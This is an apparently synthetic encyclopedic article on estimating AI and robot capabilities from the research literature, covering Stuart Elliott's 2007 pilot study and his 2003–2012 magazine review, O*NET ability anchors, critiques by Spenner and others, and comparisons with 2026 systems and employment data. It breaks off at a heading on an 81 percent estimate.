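# Measuring AI and robotics capability from the research literature

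## What a research paper can show about a machine's abilities

One way to find out what AI systems and robots can do is to read the articles in which researchers describe them. A reviewer gathers journal articles, conference papers and preprints (together, the publication record), notes what each system achieved, and then estimates how capable the technology is and how quickly it is changing. Some reviewers also compare the machines with the abilities that human jobs require. The main attempts range from a 2007 pilot study, in which one economist read a small set of articles, to a 2026 audit in which a language model sorted more than 100,000 records. The unit of evidence in all of them is a paper in which researchers report that a particular machine did a particular thing.

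### One robot and one refrigerator

The economist Stuart Elliott (2014), in *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, listed tasks that research systems had recently performed, including retrieving and delivering drinks and laundry in an apartment. Elliott did not name the source for that entry, but an article in one of the magazines sampled for the study fits it well. Stückler, Holz and Behnke (2012), in *Demonstrating Everyday Manipulation Skills in RoboCup@Home*, described how their two robots, Cosero and Dynamaid, won an international contest for household robots in Istanbul in 2011. The contest took place in an arena laid out like an apartment. Teams had two days to map it and to train their robots to recognise about 20 small objects. After that, the rules forbade remote control and physical help. In the final, Dynamaid opened a refrigerator, took out a bottle of orange juice and put it on the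 breakfast table. In an earlier round, Cosero picked white laundry off the floor and dropped it in the correct basket, which a person had pointed out beforehand.

This is good evidence that in 2011 at least one machine could pull open a refrigerator door, grip a bottle, carry it and set it down without anyone steering it. It doesn't show that the robot could have done this in a stranger's kitchen without two days of preparation, or that it could have found a bottle on a high shelf. The robots gripped things between the floor and a height of about one metre, and their method for opening doors suited only doors without a latch.

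Stückler and colleagues reported that their robot, Cosero, only partly succeeded in switching on a hotplate. They also reported that in a real shopping mall, speech recognition failed in the unfamiliar acoustics, which made it harder for the robot to take an order. Statements in which researchers name a constraint on their own system or a failure of it are reported limitations. Readers can often learn more about the extent of an ability from these limitations than from the successes.

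### What "demonstrated" means

A demonstrated capability is a task that researchers report a named system performing under stated conditions, even if the system is unreliable or not in use anywhere else. The juice bottle example qualifies, as does a chatbot's score on a medical exam if the researchers name the chatbot and describe the test.

Measuring reliability requires repeated trials. Stückler and colleagues concluded that their robots solved the predefined tests with high reliability, but their account of the contest gives an outcome for each test and a points total (8,462 going into the final, against 6,625 for the runners-up), with no count of repeated attempts. The points rank the Bonn team above the other 18 teams that week, but they don't measure how often its robots fail. If a robot succeeds in a single attempt, its true success rate could still be as low as 5 percent, at the usual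 95 percent confidence level. Raising that lower bound to 95 percent would take 59 successes in a row under the same conditions.

A demonstration also doesn't mean that anyone will soon buy the technology. Elliott noted that the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide use, can be several decades. Even electronic invoicing, which isn't technically hard, can take that long to spread fully, because firms have to invest and people have to give up a system they know. Research techniques may also need to become cheaper or faster before they can be widely used.

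A system might also have performed differently if it had been tested differently. This is a large unknown with language models, because their results depend on elicitation settings, such as the prompt, the tools the model may use, and whether its step-by-step reasoning mode is on. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites findings from two organisations that test AI models. Apollo Research observed that models that fail a bare test often succeed with tools and better prompts. METR found that on certain multi-step tasks, such choices made more difference than moving from one model version to the next.

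Successes and failures therefore do not carry equal weight. A success shows that the frontier, meaning the highest level of capability that any system has reached at a given date, is at least that high. If one robot fetched the juice, then robots can fetch juice, at least there and at least once. A failure is evidence only about the limits of the configuration tested. A reported success can still overstate capability, because a model may score well on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) after having already seen the questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 ChatGPT studies, which found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within about a year.

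### From the machine to the map

Several human decisions separate a robot's performance in one test from a general statement about robots. Engineers design a system with particular tasks in mind, then test it under rules set by them or by a competition committee. They write up the test and decide which conditions and failures to include. Editors and referees accept or reject the article, unless the engineers simply post it as a preprint. Later, a reviewer who wants to map the whole field draws up a sampling frame, the set of venues, dates and search terms that determines which papers can enter the study. If the article falls inside the frame, the reviewer reads it, or has software read it, and places the machine's performance on a scale.

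Elliott based an argument on the acceptance step. The systems in the sampled magazines presumably worked well enough to give promising results and were still novel enough to be worth an article, so a collection of such articles should show the limits of what is feasible. It will contain little about abilities that became routine years ago, and it will leave out most projects that never worked.

Systems drop out at every step, and not at random, so the finished account can differ a good deal from what machines can actually do. Details drop out too. If the Bonn article is the source of Elliott's entry about drinks and laundry, the entry kept the word "apartment" but left out the two days of mapping and the 20 objects the robot had practised with. Elliott did look for limits in the articles, to guard against too much optimism, but a one-line entry has no room for most of them.

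### Four dates

The Bonn robots competed in 2011, the article came out in June 2012, and Elliott's essay described the drinks-fetching robot in the spring of 2014. A three-year delay is tolerable for a forecast that looks two decades ahead, as Elliott's did, but it would be far too long for a statement about what the best language model can do now.

Four dates matter when a paper evaluates a language model: when the developer released the model, when the researchers tested it (the evaluation date), when the paper appeared, and when someone reads the paper. A laboratory robot has no release date, so the nearest equivalent is the date its builders finished it.

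In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured how old the newest model in each of 40 studies was when the study came out, between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so the figures describe only those 40, not the field. Preprints can also test only old models. In three posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

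A paper may appear long after the release of the model it tests, either because the researchers chose an old model or because they tested a new one and then waited for a journal to publish the results. The evaluation date would show which happened, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that date in only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full.

In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the mean time from the release of the newest model family a study names to the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Medical researchers did move to newer models over this period, but more slowly than developers released them. Had they kept to their 2023 mix, the mean would have reached almost 33 months as those models aged.

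A result can also become misleading as it ages, which Iacono attributes partly to grammar. The statement that a given model scored 68 percent when queried in September 2024 stays true. If a writer drops the date and says that large language models score 68 percent, the result becomes a claim about whatever models exist when someone reads the sentence. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a second-tier 2023 model that researchers tested in 2024 and others cite in 2026, when readers are using 2026 models. Iacono expects results about students' trust or hospital workflow to hold up longer than accuracy scores and rankings.

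### The O\*NET ability scale

A reviewer needs a common scale to compare very different machines, and Elliott borrowed one from the study of jobs. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, records how much of each of 52 abilities an occupation requires. Most of the database comes from surveys of people who do the jobs, but trained analysts rate the abilities because job holders find those concepts harder to understand, as the psychologist Suzanne Tsacoumis explained at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*. According to O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts rate each ability, and a rating is flagged if its 95 percent confidence interval extends more than one point to either side.

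The scale has seven levels. (The database itself allows values from 0 to 7.) Example tasks, known as anchor tasks, fix the meaning of some of them, usually levels 2, 4 and 6. For language, Elliott summed the anchors up like this: reading a street sign is level 2, writing a letter of recommendation or giving multistep instructions is level 4, and lecturing on a technical subject is level 6. O\*NET in fact rates several language abilities separately, each with anchors of its own. The current wording for three of them, from O\*NET's *Level Scale Anchors*, is close to this:

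| Ability | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | A television commercial | A coach's spoken instructions for a sport | A lecture on advanced physics |
| Understanding writing | Highway signs | An apartment lease | An instruction book on repairing AI systems |
| Speaking | Ordering at a restaurant drive-thru | Giving instructions to a lost motorist | Explaining advanced genetics to first-year college students |

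The anchors sometimes change. In an older release of the same file, the level 6 reading task was a book on repairing missile guidance systems, and the level 2 speaking task was cancelling a newspaper delivery by phone. O\*NET's staff later checked the 261 anchors for abilities and skills for obsolete or confusing examples and rewrote 89. The level numbers did not change, so anyone who compares a machine's rating from 2007 with one from 2026 should check which examples the raters saw.

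A reviewer rates a machine by choosing the anchor its task most resembles, which can be awkward, as it is with Cosero. One contest test used spoken commands with three parts, such as going to a place, fetching a named object and bringing it back, and Cosero carried out part of one such command. That looks a lot like following a coach's instructions, which is level 4. However, Cosero's speech software matched sentences to a grammar that its makers had written in advance, so it almost certainly could not have followed a television commercial, which is level 2. The scale ranks tasks by how hard they are for people, and a person who can follow the coach can follow the commercial. Machines may acquire abilities in a different order. A rating of 4 for a machine means that it did something resembling a level 4 task, and a reader cannot assume that it can also do the easier tasks.

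### Why anyone reads papers for this

Despite their weaknesses, research papers are worth using, mainly because the alternatives are worse or narrower. A paper is dated, anyone can get it and check it, and it usually describes the machine and the test in more detail than a press release or news story. Elliott thought the anecdotal articles that appear with each new technology were too thin a basis for judging the full range of capabilities, and chose magazines technical enough to give details but still readable for a non-specialist. Papers also cover very different machines. Benchmark scores allow finer comparisons, but only among systems that can take the same test, and no single test suits both an insurance underwriting program and a robot that picks up lettuce. The diffusion lag also makes papers useful to anyone interested in the future of work. If capabilities appear in research long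 before employers adopt them, the literature gives some advance notice.

Researchers have read this literature in three ways. Elliott closely read a small sample, which preserves detail about conditions and failures but relies on few articles and one person's judgement of them. Others count papers or collect benchmark scores across large collections. This reveals trends that a few dozen articles could not, but omits most of what happened in any one test. The most recent approach is to audit the literature itself. Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 candidate records, kept the 18,574 that evaluated a named language model, and examined how far those models were behind the best available at the time and how broadly the conclusions were worded. They did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit cannot show whether a newer model would have done better.

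## The 2007 pilot study and its projections for 2030

Stuart Elliott made the earliest of these attempts in 2007, when he directed the Board on Testing and Assessment at the National Research Council. He thought that progress in computing might require major changes in education and that schools would need at least a decade to make them, so studying only the past effects of computers on work would reveal the problem too late. He therefore tried to estimate what computers would be able to do in 2030 and how many existing jobs they could then do. He presented a pilot version at a workshop on 31 May and 1 June that year. According to the National Academies summary, he told the audience that he wanted help improving the approach and did not claim that the results were right.

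### From 52 abilities to four ratings

Elliott started with the 52 abilities in the O\*NET database and discarded 30 because he believed that computers were already better at them than people. He may have had in mind abilities such as facility with numbers, whose anchor tasks in the current O\*NET wording range from adding 2 and 7 to computing the interest on an investment. Discarding an ability had the same effect on the final result as giving computers the highest rating for it, because no job could then be classed as beyond computers for requiring that ability. He therefore excluded more than half of the scales based on his own general knowledge, before he had rated any articles.

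Elliott sorted the remaining 22 abilities into language, reasoning, vision and movement. He then looked for recent articles that described active research in enough detail to compare with O\*NET's anchor tasks. One of his sources for language, *Building Agents to Serve Customers* (Barbuceanu, Fox and colleagues, 2004), described software that let customers say what they wanted in ordinary language instead of hunting through a website. A planning program then searched for a solution that would satisfy both the customer and the company. A second language source, *Steps toward a Cognitive Vision System* (Nagel, 2004), described a program that turned video of a scene into text, and Elliott cited it for describing the movement of cars in traffic. The program extracted the scene's geometry and used a form of logic that can handle time and vagueness to translate it into concepts. A separate module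 wrote the sentences.

Elliott rated language at level 4, comparable to writing a letter of recommendation. That is generous for a program that can talk only about traffic, but reasonable given the length and structure of what such programs could produce. He rated reasoning at level 5, and vision and movement at level 3.

The National Academies summary names the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as the source of the articles, and the workshop's reference list credits both of these papers to it. This is wrong for at least these two, which appeared in *AI Magazine*, in the volume and on the pages that the list gives. The rest of the sample may well have come from there too, because Elliott used *AI Magazine* again for his later, larger review. Such a magazine tends to print overviews by the people who built the systems, with fewer measured results than a technical journal would require.

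### Two decades from article to workplace

Elliott turned these ratings into a forecast by assuming that researchers and firms would develop the ideas in the current literature over the next decade, and that the results would spread widely in the following decade. On this assumption, the customer-service software of 2004 would be mature by about 2014 and common by about 2024. Two decades from the workshop is 2027, a little before his target year.

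The levels "for 2030" are thus the levels that Elliott expected the research of the mid-2000s to support once other people had finished the work, not an estimate of the frontier in 2030. The forecast could not account for a technique that nobody had thought of in 2007, even if it went from first idea to wide use in ten years. Elliott had good reason to expect long diffusion lags, but he assumed the same 20-year lag for every technology, gave no range, and did not test the assumption.

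In *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball*, an *Education Week* report on the workshop, Cech (2007) wrote that Elliott based the projections partly on Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, computing power would grow roughly 41,000-fold between 2007 and 2030. If the rate held, Elliott said, computers would be able to do effectively all current human work by 2100, or even by 2050.

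### Which jobs came within reach

The last step was to compare the four projected levels with the levels that occupations require. SSTI, a US nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development, reported that Elliott had data for 93 of the 96 occupational groups in the federal classification. The gap was in military occupations. In this scheme computers can take over an occupation only if they reach the required level in all four areas, so extra reasoning power cannot make up for poor eyesight. Elliott's figures for two occupations show how the comparison works:

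| | Language | Reasoning | Vision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in 2030, as projected | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Top executives | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| K-12 teachers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Top executives need one level more in both language and vision than Elliott projected for computers, so he expected no major effect on them. K-12 teachers don't need more than the projected level in any area, so he projected that computers would be able to substitute for most of them. In language, the required and projected levels are both 4, so if Elliott had rated the language systems one level lower, he would have counted teachers as safe from substitution.

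Across the economy, he found that computers could substitute for people in occupations that employed 60 percent of the workforce. The share varied enormously from one group to another, as a selection from the 22 major groups shows:

| Occupational group | Share of all employment (%) | Projected displacement within the group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 93 |
| Office and administrative support | 17 | 90 |
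| Food preparation and serving | 8 | 88 |
| Personal care and service | 3 | 81 |
| Education, training and library | 6 | 74 |
| Transportation and material moving | 7 | 64 |
| Production | 7 | 53 |
| Management | 6 | 41 |
| Construction and extraction | 5 | 39 |
| Computer and mathematical science | 2 | 21 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4 | 12 |
| Health care practitioners | 5 | 10 |
| Legal | 1 | 6 |

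Sales, office work and food service account for more than half of the 60 percent, because they are large groups and Elliott projected that AI and robotics could do almost all of their jobs. Management is at 41 percent even though top executives are safe, so most of that figure must come from lower-level managers.

*I for one welcome our new computer overlords*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), first suggests that Elliott may have undervalued tacit knowledge and the social side of work, since teachers and librarians scored 74 percent. It then rejects this explanation because a method with that flaw would hardly have given repairers a low score. But the repairers' score may have another cause. In his later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott placed maintenance among the jobs that need a medium level of vision and movement, which would probably put it above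 the pilot's level 3. Physical demands alone could therefore explain the repairers' low score, in which case it would not show whether the method undervalued teachers.

Elliott warned the audience, "you are not supposed to believe any of this," because the study was only a pilot. He told Cech that it was a "coarse approximation" of the full analysis he was proposing.

### Spenner's objections

The organisers had asked Kenneth Spenner, a sociologist at Duke University, to respond. Spenner called the paper fascinating and the 60 percent figure astounding, then went through what he described as its "absolutely heroic assumptions."

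He began with the hardware, suggesting that Elliott model several rates of improvement because colleagues in computer science had told him that memory, data transfer speed, power consumption and heat might all hold back progress. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow about 2,900-fold by 2030, one fourteenth of the growth under Elliott's assumption of doubling every 18 months. It is much less clear how many levels on an ability scale that 14-fold difference is worth, and this cannot be worked out from Moore's Law.

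Spenner also doubted that the articles represented the state of AI research. He proposed enlarging the sample and asking a group of AI experts to judge independently whether it was a sound basis for extrapolation. With so few articles, the rating for a whole area can depend on whether the sample includes one impressive system.

Another weakness was that a single person had made the ratings. Spenner compared this to dead reckoning, in which a navigator estimates a ship's position without checking it against landmarks. He joked that Elliott might be reliable for now but could change fields. He proposed having professional job analysts rate the machines described in the articles as they would rate an occupation, which would have brought the pilot closer to O\*NET's practice of using several analysts. Elliott's later work suggests that the worry was justified. When he reviewed articles from 2003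 to 2012, including some about customer-service and traffic-video systems like those in the pilot, he put research systems at about level 4 in all four areas. For reasoning, that is one level lower than in 2007, and progress in AI cannot explain a fall. So even the same rater's ratings could differ by about a level, which is enough to move K-12 teachers across the line.

O\*NET rates skills and knowledge as well as abilities, and Spenner wanted industrial-organisational psychologists, who study people at work, to judge whether Elliott had picked the right set of measures. One O\*NET skill relevant to teaching is learning strategies, whose level 4 anchor task is to find another approach for trainees who are having difficulties. Helen Ladd, an economist at Duke, said at the workshop that software could not yet respond to the variation in what children need to know, and she told Cech that the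 projection for teachers was "a little absurd." The pilot had no scale for this ability. Elliott replied that the cognitive abilities teachers use were already within the scope of current research, but he granted that he had left out their social and emotional role. He suggested extending the method to O\*NET's measures of social skills.

Spenner's longest criticism was of the pilot's assumptions about what happens once a technology exists. He said the pilot assumed that firms adopt technology "swiftly, smoothly, and efficiently," whereas historians of railways, electricity and flexible manufacturing have found adoption to be jerky and troubled. The model left out the cost of switching systems, opposition from workers and the way organisations behave. It also assumed that technology affects jobs only by destroying them. Spenner asked the audience to imagine applying the method 30 years earlier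 to digital telephone switching. It would have correctly predicted the end of the telephone operator but missed the call centres and telemarketing firms that grew up around the toll-free numbers the new switches made possible. As far as he knew, no technology of the past 200 years had only eliminated occupations and raised skill demands, as the pilot assumed computers would.

This last criticism weakens the 60 percent figure the most, but it does not apply to the four ability ratings, which could be correct even if the criticism is right. Spenner himself thought the approach had great promise and was worth improving.

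### What Elliott meant by displacement

Elliott objected when people read the 60 percent figure as a forecast of unemployment. It is the share of 2004 jobs that would be vulnerable if the workers in them kept their current skills. He expected employment to shift towards abilities that computers did not have. There would still be teachers in 2030, for example, but they might have higher levels of ability than the teachers of 2007. He told Cech that keeping most workers ahead of the machines would require unprecedented investment in educating both children and adults by the next decade. At the same workshop, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gave a much less alarming forecast, projecting that jobs in teaching, training and libraries would grow by 20 percent between 2004 and 2014. Both forecasts can be true, since the Bureau's concerns the number of jobs over ten years and Elliott's concerns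 what those jobs would demand by 2030.

The moderator, psychologist Christopher Sager, suggested that the method might be better at predicting turmoil in an occupation than its disappearance. Elliott agreed. He said that if computers could replace an occupation's current cluster of skills, the occupation would either change or disappear, and he did not mind which job titles survived.

The economist David Autor also asked why Elliott had considered only absolute advantage, meaning whether a computer does a task better than a person, and had ignored comparative advantage. In standard economics, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better party benefits from concentrating on the tasks where its lead is greatest and leaving the rest to the other. Autor added that machines had already taken over much of farming and manufacturing, yet the US economy was at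 full employment.

Elliott answered that companies would go on hiring people for as long as people were better at something, and that the argument from trade fails only in an eventual state where computers do everything better and the economy can run without human labour. This answer defends a claim about a much more distant future than the one in his table. At levels 4, 5, 3 and 3, people would still be better at a great deal, so Autor's point holds for 2030 on Elliott's numbers. According to SSTI, Elliott did look further ahead in the paper, speculating that in the coming decades parts of the population would become essentially unemployable because they could not compete with computers even if they worked for nothing.

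Sager asked whether Elliott could test the method on the past. Elliott thought it possible to go back and predict how mechanical calculators and engines would replace human skills, but he did not know how to find clear examples of technologies that could have replaced a human skill and did not. Without such cases, a test could not show how often the method wrongly predicts that a technology will replace a skill.

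### The ability levels in 2026

Enough time has passed to partly test the pilot's projections. No published study appears to have rated the systems of 2026 from a sample of articles the way Elliott did. Elliott used the same general approach to review later articles in his essay and in a handbook chapter on the 2030s (Elliott 2017), but both reviews predate current AI models. Any comparison with 2026 therefore has to match well-documented results with the current wording of O\*NET's anchor tasks.

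For language, the projected level 4 corresponds to tasks such as understanding an apartment lease. For reasoning, the only anchor task at the projected level 5 is deciding which factors to consider when selecting stocks, and designing an aircraft wing is one level higher. Current systems are past both projections. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of two models, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* adds that a team of 1,000 copies of the model formalised the proof with very little human help. Reading and restating a proof of that difficulty is much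 harder than understanding a lease.

These results also come from a product that anyone can buy. Elliott was forecasting technology in wide use, so a laboratory demonstration alone would not have met his standard.

Physical work lags behind. Anthropic reported only "substantial progress" on robotics evaluations, and Mint reports a 64.9 percent success rate for Fable 5.2 on the robotics benchmark RoboDojo. Nobody can convert a figure like that into an O\*NET level. The projected level 3 for movement is hard to check anyway, because most of the relevant scales have no anchor task at that level. On the scale for arm and hand steadiness, level 3 falls between lighting a candle and threading a needle.

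Elliott correctly expected machines to do better in language and reasoning than in vision and movement. He was too cautious about how far language and reasoning would go, in large part because of the 20-year rule. His forecast allowed every idea a decade to spread, but generative AI spread in under three years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by August 2025 economists were already measuring changes in employment that followed the widespread adoption of generative AI.

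### The jobs in 2026

The pilot's reasoning implies that machines that exceed the required levels of ability should be able to do the work. Researchers can now test this directly by giving AI systems real jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and it measures how often evaluators judge an AI system's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a stone of a different cut. The system receives a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold.

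When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That rise is very fast, but the best system still falls short on more than half of the projects, even though the work requires no physical movement. Weak vision may explain part of the shortfall, since a project like the ring depends heavily on it.

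Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result using tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of them had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Both tests suggest that a job requires more than the sum of its rated abilities, which was roughly Spenner's point about the choice of measures.

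Employment has changed much less than machine capabilities have. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The 19 percent is a relative figure, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. The gap has widened steadily since the same economists first reported it in August 2025. Its cause is disputed, and economists at Google attributed the fall among young workers to interest rates (Fortune, 2026).

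Customer service is a useful test case because one of the systems in the pilot dealt with it and it belongs to office and administrative support, the group with a projected displacement of 90 percent. It also includes many of the call-centre jobs that, in Spenner's example, the method would not have predicted. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, used the same payroll data to publish employment figures for customer service representatives by age from 2021 to 2026. Employment of the youngest workers fell after the launch of ChatGPT, while employment of older workers held roughly steady or grew. By Elliott's rule, the 2004 software should have been in wide use by about 2024. Software that talks to customers is now common and far better than the 2004 version, but most customer service jobs remain.

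The ranking of occupations may also need revising. Elliott projected that computers would displace 21 percent of computer and mathematical jobs, against 74 percent in education. Programming has since become one of AI's strongest skills. Mint reports that Fable 5.2, working as more than 1,000 agents, helped build a working operating system from scratch in eight days.

None of this refutes the displacement forecast, because just over three years remain until 2030. Counting jobs in 2030 will not settle the matter either, because Elliott allowed for occupations that survive by changing. A country with as many teachers in 2030 as in 2004 could still fit his projection if the teachers were doing more demanding work. Testing the projection would require comparing the ability levels that O\*NET recorded for each occupation in the 2000s with those it records in 2030. Spenner warned about such comparisons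 at the same workshop. The occupational classification had already changed more than once in O\*NET's first seven years, and when one occupation splits into several, there may be no good way to match the old ratings with the new. Raters who can see the earlier scores may also adjust them instead of rating the work afresh, as analysts did when they updated the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor, and a real change in the work could then go unrecorded.

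## The review of two magazines, 2003 to 2012

Elliott's second study covered ten years of articles, so he could look for change within the period as well as rate the systems. As in the pilot, he compared them with O\*NET's anchor tasks and estimated what share of US jobs required no more than the systems could do. He published the results in his 2014 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, and a second version in a handbook chapter, *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills* (2017). In the essay he rated what research systems had already done, without setting a target year like the pilot's 2030. He expected that refining these systems and getting them into workplaces would take a few decades.

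### The choice of magazines

The two magazines were *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, published by the engineering society IEEE. Both of the pilot's identifiable language sources had come from *AI Magazine*. Adding the robotics magazine gave Elliott a source devoted to machine vision and movement, the two areas where the pilot's ratings were lowest.

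Elliott wanted magazines that covered a wide range of specialised research and were detailed but readable, so that an economist could tell what a machine had done. He would have learned less from a technical paper full of error rates, though a computer scientist would have learned more.

He did not check his assumption that articles in such magazines describe what is newly feasible and still novel. An editor may also print an article because it explains an established project clearly or suits a themed issue. Spenner had suggested in 2007 that a group of AI experts review the sample, but the essay mentions no such group and gives no rule for choosing among the articles in each magazine.

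### About 40 machines

Elliott found 15 articles on systems with language capabilities, 21 on reasoning, 22 on vision and 17 on movement. A few of the tasks give an idea of the variety:

| Area | Articles | Tasks from 2003 to 2007 | Tasks from 2008 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 15 | Translating car assembly instructions; role-playing with students in a military training simulation | Answering museum visitors' questions; talking about directions and the weather |
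| Reasoning | 21 | Making underwriting decisions on long-term care insurance; spotting facts that could point to a terrorist plan | Processing immigration and marriage forms; estimating the age of landforms |
| Vision | 22 | Locating pallets in a factory; guiding a robot's grip on a lettuce | Rapidly identifying types of fish; recognising chess pieces by their location |
| Movement | 17 | Playing ping-pong; using an elevator | Learning to play ball-and-cup; collecting trash from public streets |

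The four counts add up to 75, but many systems appear under several headings. Merging the entries that seem to describe the same machine leaves roughly 40 systems. The robot that fetched drinks and laundry, for example, counts towards language, vision and movement. All nine movement tasks that Elliott listed for the later years also appear in some form in his vision list, which makes sense, since a robot that builds towers of blocks has to see the blocks. The ratings for vision and movement therefore rest on largely the same robots, and if Elliott misjudged one of them, the error would affect both ratings.

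Elliott found the reasoning systems' performance striking. Programs solved crosswords, played the television quiz Jeopardy and analysed landform data, all at an expert level. Another replaced medical researchers in screening articles for a systematic review. In several other cases, though, the good result came from a person and a program working together. The insurance program decided easy cases but only gave the underwriters guidance on difficult ones. Another program made call-centre staff much better at diagnosing appliance faults, and a third produced rough atomic models of proteins that saved experts time in making refined ones. These results show that a program can improve an expert's work, but they are weaker evidence that it could do the work alone.

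### Limits of topic, setting and length

To guard against over-optimism, Elliott looked for limits, which were often constraints on the range of topics or the complexity of the setting.

A topic limit can matter a great deal. One system in the list answered questions from an advanced high-school chemistry test, explained its answers, and scored about as well as the average student in the course. This seems to be the first stage of Project Halo, which Vulcan Inc. ran in the hope of building a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer science questions. According to *Project Halo Update*, a later *AI Magazine* article, Vulcan asked AI experts to represent 70 pages of the chemistry syllabus in a form that a computer could reason with. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* adds that three groups of researchers each built a system and that the work cost $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages.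 The exam result applies to the material on those pages. Each additional page would have needed more work by experts, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would do on the rest of the syllabus.

For language, Elliott added his own measure, the length of text that a system could handle. This was often a few pages, which is more than single words and sentences but far less than a whole lecture or book. He admitted that length is a crude guide, since a short poem or technical argument can be very hard to understand. But it does fit the rating scale. In O\*NET's current wording, the level 4 task for writing is a job recommendation for a subordinate, and the level 6 task is an advanced economics textbook. A system that can manage only a few pages may reach level 4 but not level 6.

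Elliott also credited some systems with adjusting their language to the listener or the situation. One gave a conference talk and kept track of the points it had made to avoid repeating them. The military training simulation, in which students practised handling a car accident involving a civilian, reasoned about emotion to choose suitable words and interpret imprecise ones.

Unlike some later researchers, Elliott did not publish a count of the limits he found, so readers of the essay cannot tell whether systems in general had fewer limits in 2012 than in 2003. The only kind of limit he followed over time was the range of topics.

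### The trend towards open topics

In the articles from 2003 to 2007, every language system worked within a single topic area. In those from 2008 to 2012, Elliott found a number of systems that attempted an unlimited range of topics by drawing on material from the Web. Four of the eight later language tasks seem to fit this description:

- solving crosswords with Web searches
- answering Jeopardy questions
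- answering written questions with Web searches
- using websites to work out how to do an unfamiliar task

The other four, such as answering museum visitors and screening medical articles, had a narrower range.

He described a similar change in reasoning. The early systems reasoned very well within narrow specialities but showed no evidence of broad, flexible common-sense reasoning. Some later systems used information from the Web to reason across many areas. But his list of reasoning tasks includes the four open-topic language tasks, so the second trend probably comes from the same systems as the first and adds little independent support.

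Looking things up is also different from having common sense. One robot used the Web to work out how to make pancakes from a packet of mix. Instructions for pancakes leave out most of what a cook already knows, for example that the bowl has to be the right way up.

Elliott did not claim a trend for vision or movement. He observed that all the vision systems identified various kinds of objects and recognised their features, particularly where they were and how they moved. For movement, he gave little more than the list of tasks. These lists could suggest progress, since cars drove through the desert in the early articles and in traffic in the later ones. But a robot in the early articles was already finding its way around people in a crowded museum, which is probably no easier than the later task of moving around a cluttered space without collisions. Elliott's only general statement about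 progress was that there had been "some indication" of it during the decade.

### How much 15 articles can show

The language trend depends on very few articles. The essay does not give the split of the 15 between the two halves of the decade, but seven and eight is a good guess. Elliott listed 16 tasks, eight for each half, and two of the early ones (asking for help in finding a conference registration booth, and giving a conference talk) look like the work of one robot.

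Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 percent of all published language systems were open-topic throughout the decade, so that nothing changed. Each early article would then have an 80 percent chance of describing a system with a restricted topic. If the seven articles were independent of one another, the chance that none of them described an open-topic system would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

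Even with no trend, about one sample in five would contain no open-topic systems in the early years. Finding none in seven articles rules out only a large true share, because the chance of that result doesn't fall to 5 percent until the share reaches about 35 percent.

The later articles somewhat strengthen the case for a trend. Four of the 15 systems were open-topic, and all four come from the later eight articles. If the date made no difference, the probability of this would be about 5 percent (70 of the 1,365 ways to choose four articles from 15), which would usually count as borderline evidence. If a reader decided that one of the four was not truly open-topic, the probability would rise to 12 percent.

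Even the 5 percent is probably too favourable. Elliott seems to have noticed the pattern after reading the articles, and anyone who compares two groups of varied systems will tend to find some difference. The articles may also not be independent, because a themed issue on question answering could supply several open-topic systems. The result also depends on which articles were chosen from the magazines. *Project Halo Update* appeared in 2010, in the later half of the decade, and describes AURA, a system that lets experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter knowledge of their own subjects. Elliott's later list has no matching entry. Adding this one restricted system to the sample would raise the probability from 5 to 7 percent.

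Elliott was right about the direction, since today's language models accept questions on almost any topic. But 15 articles were too few to establish it at the time.

### The 81 percent estimate

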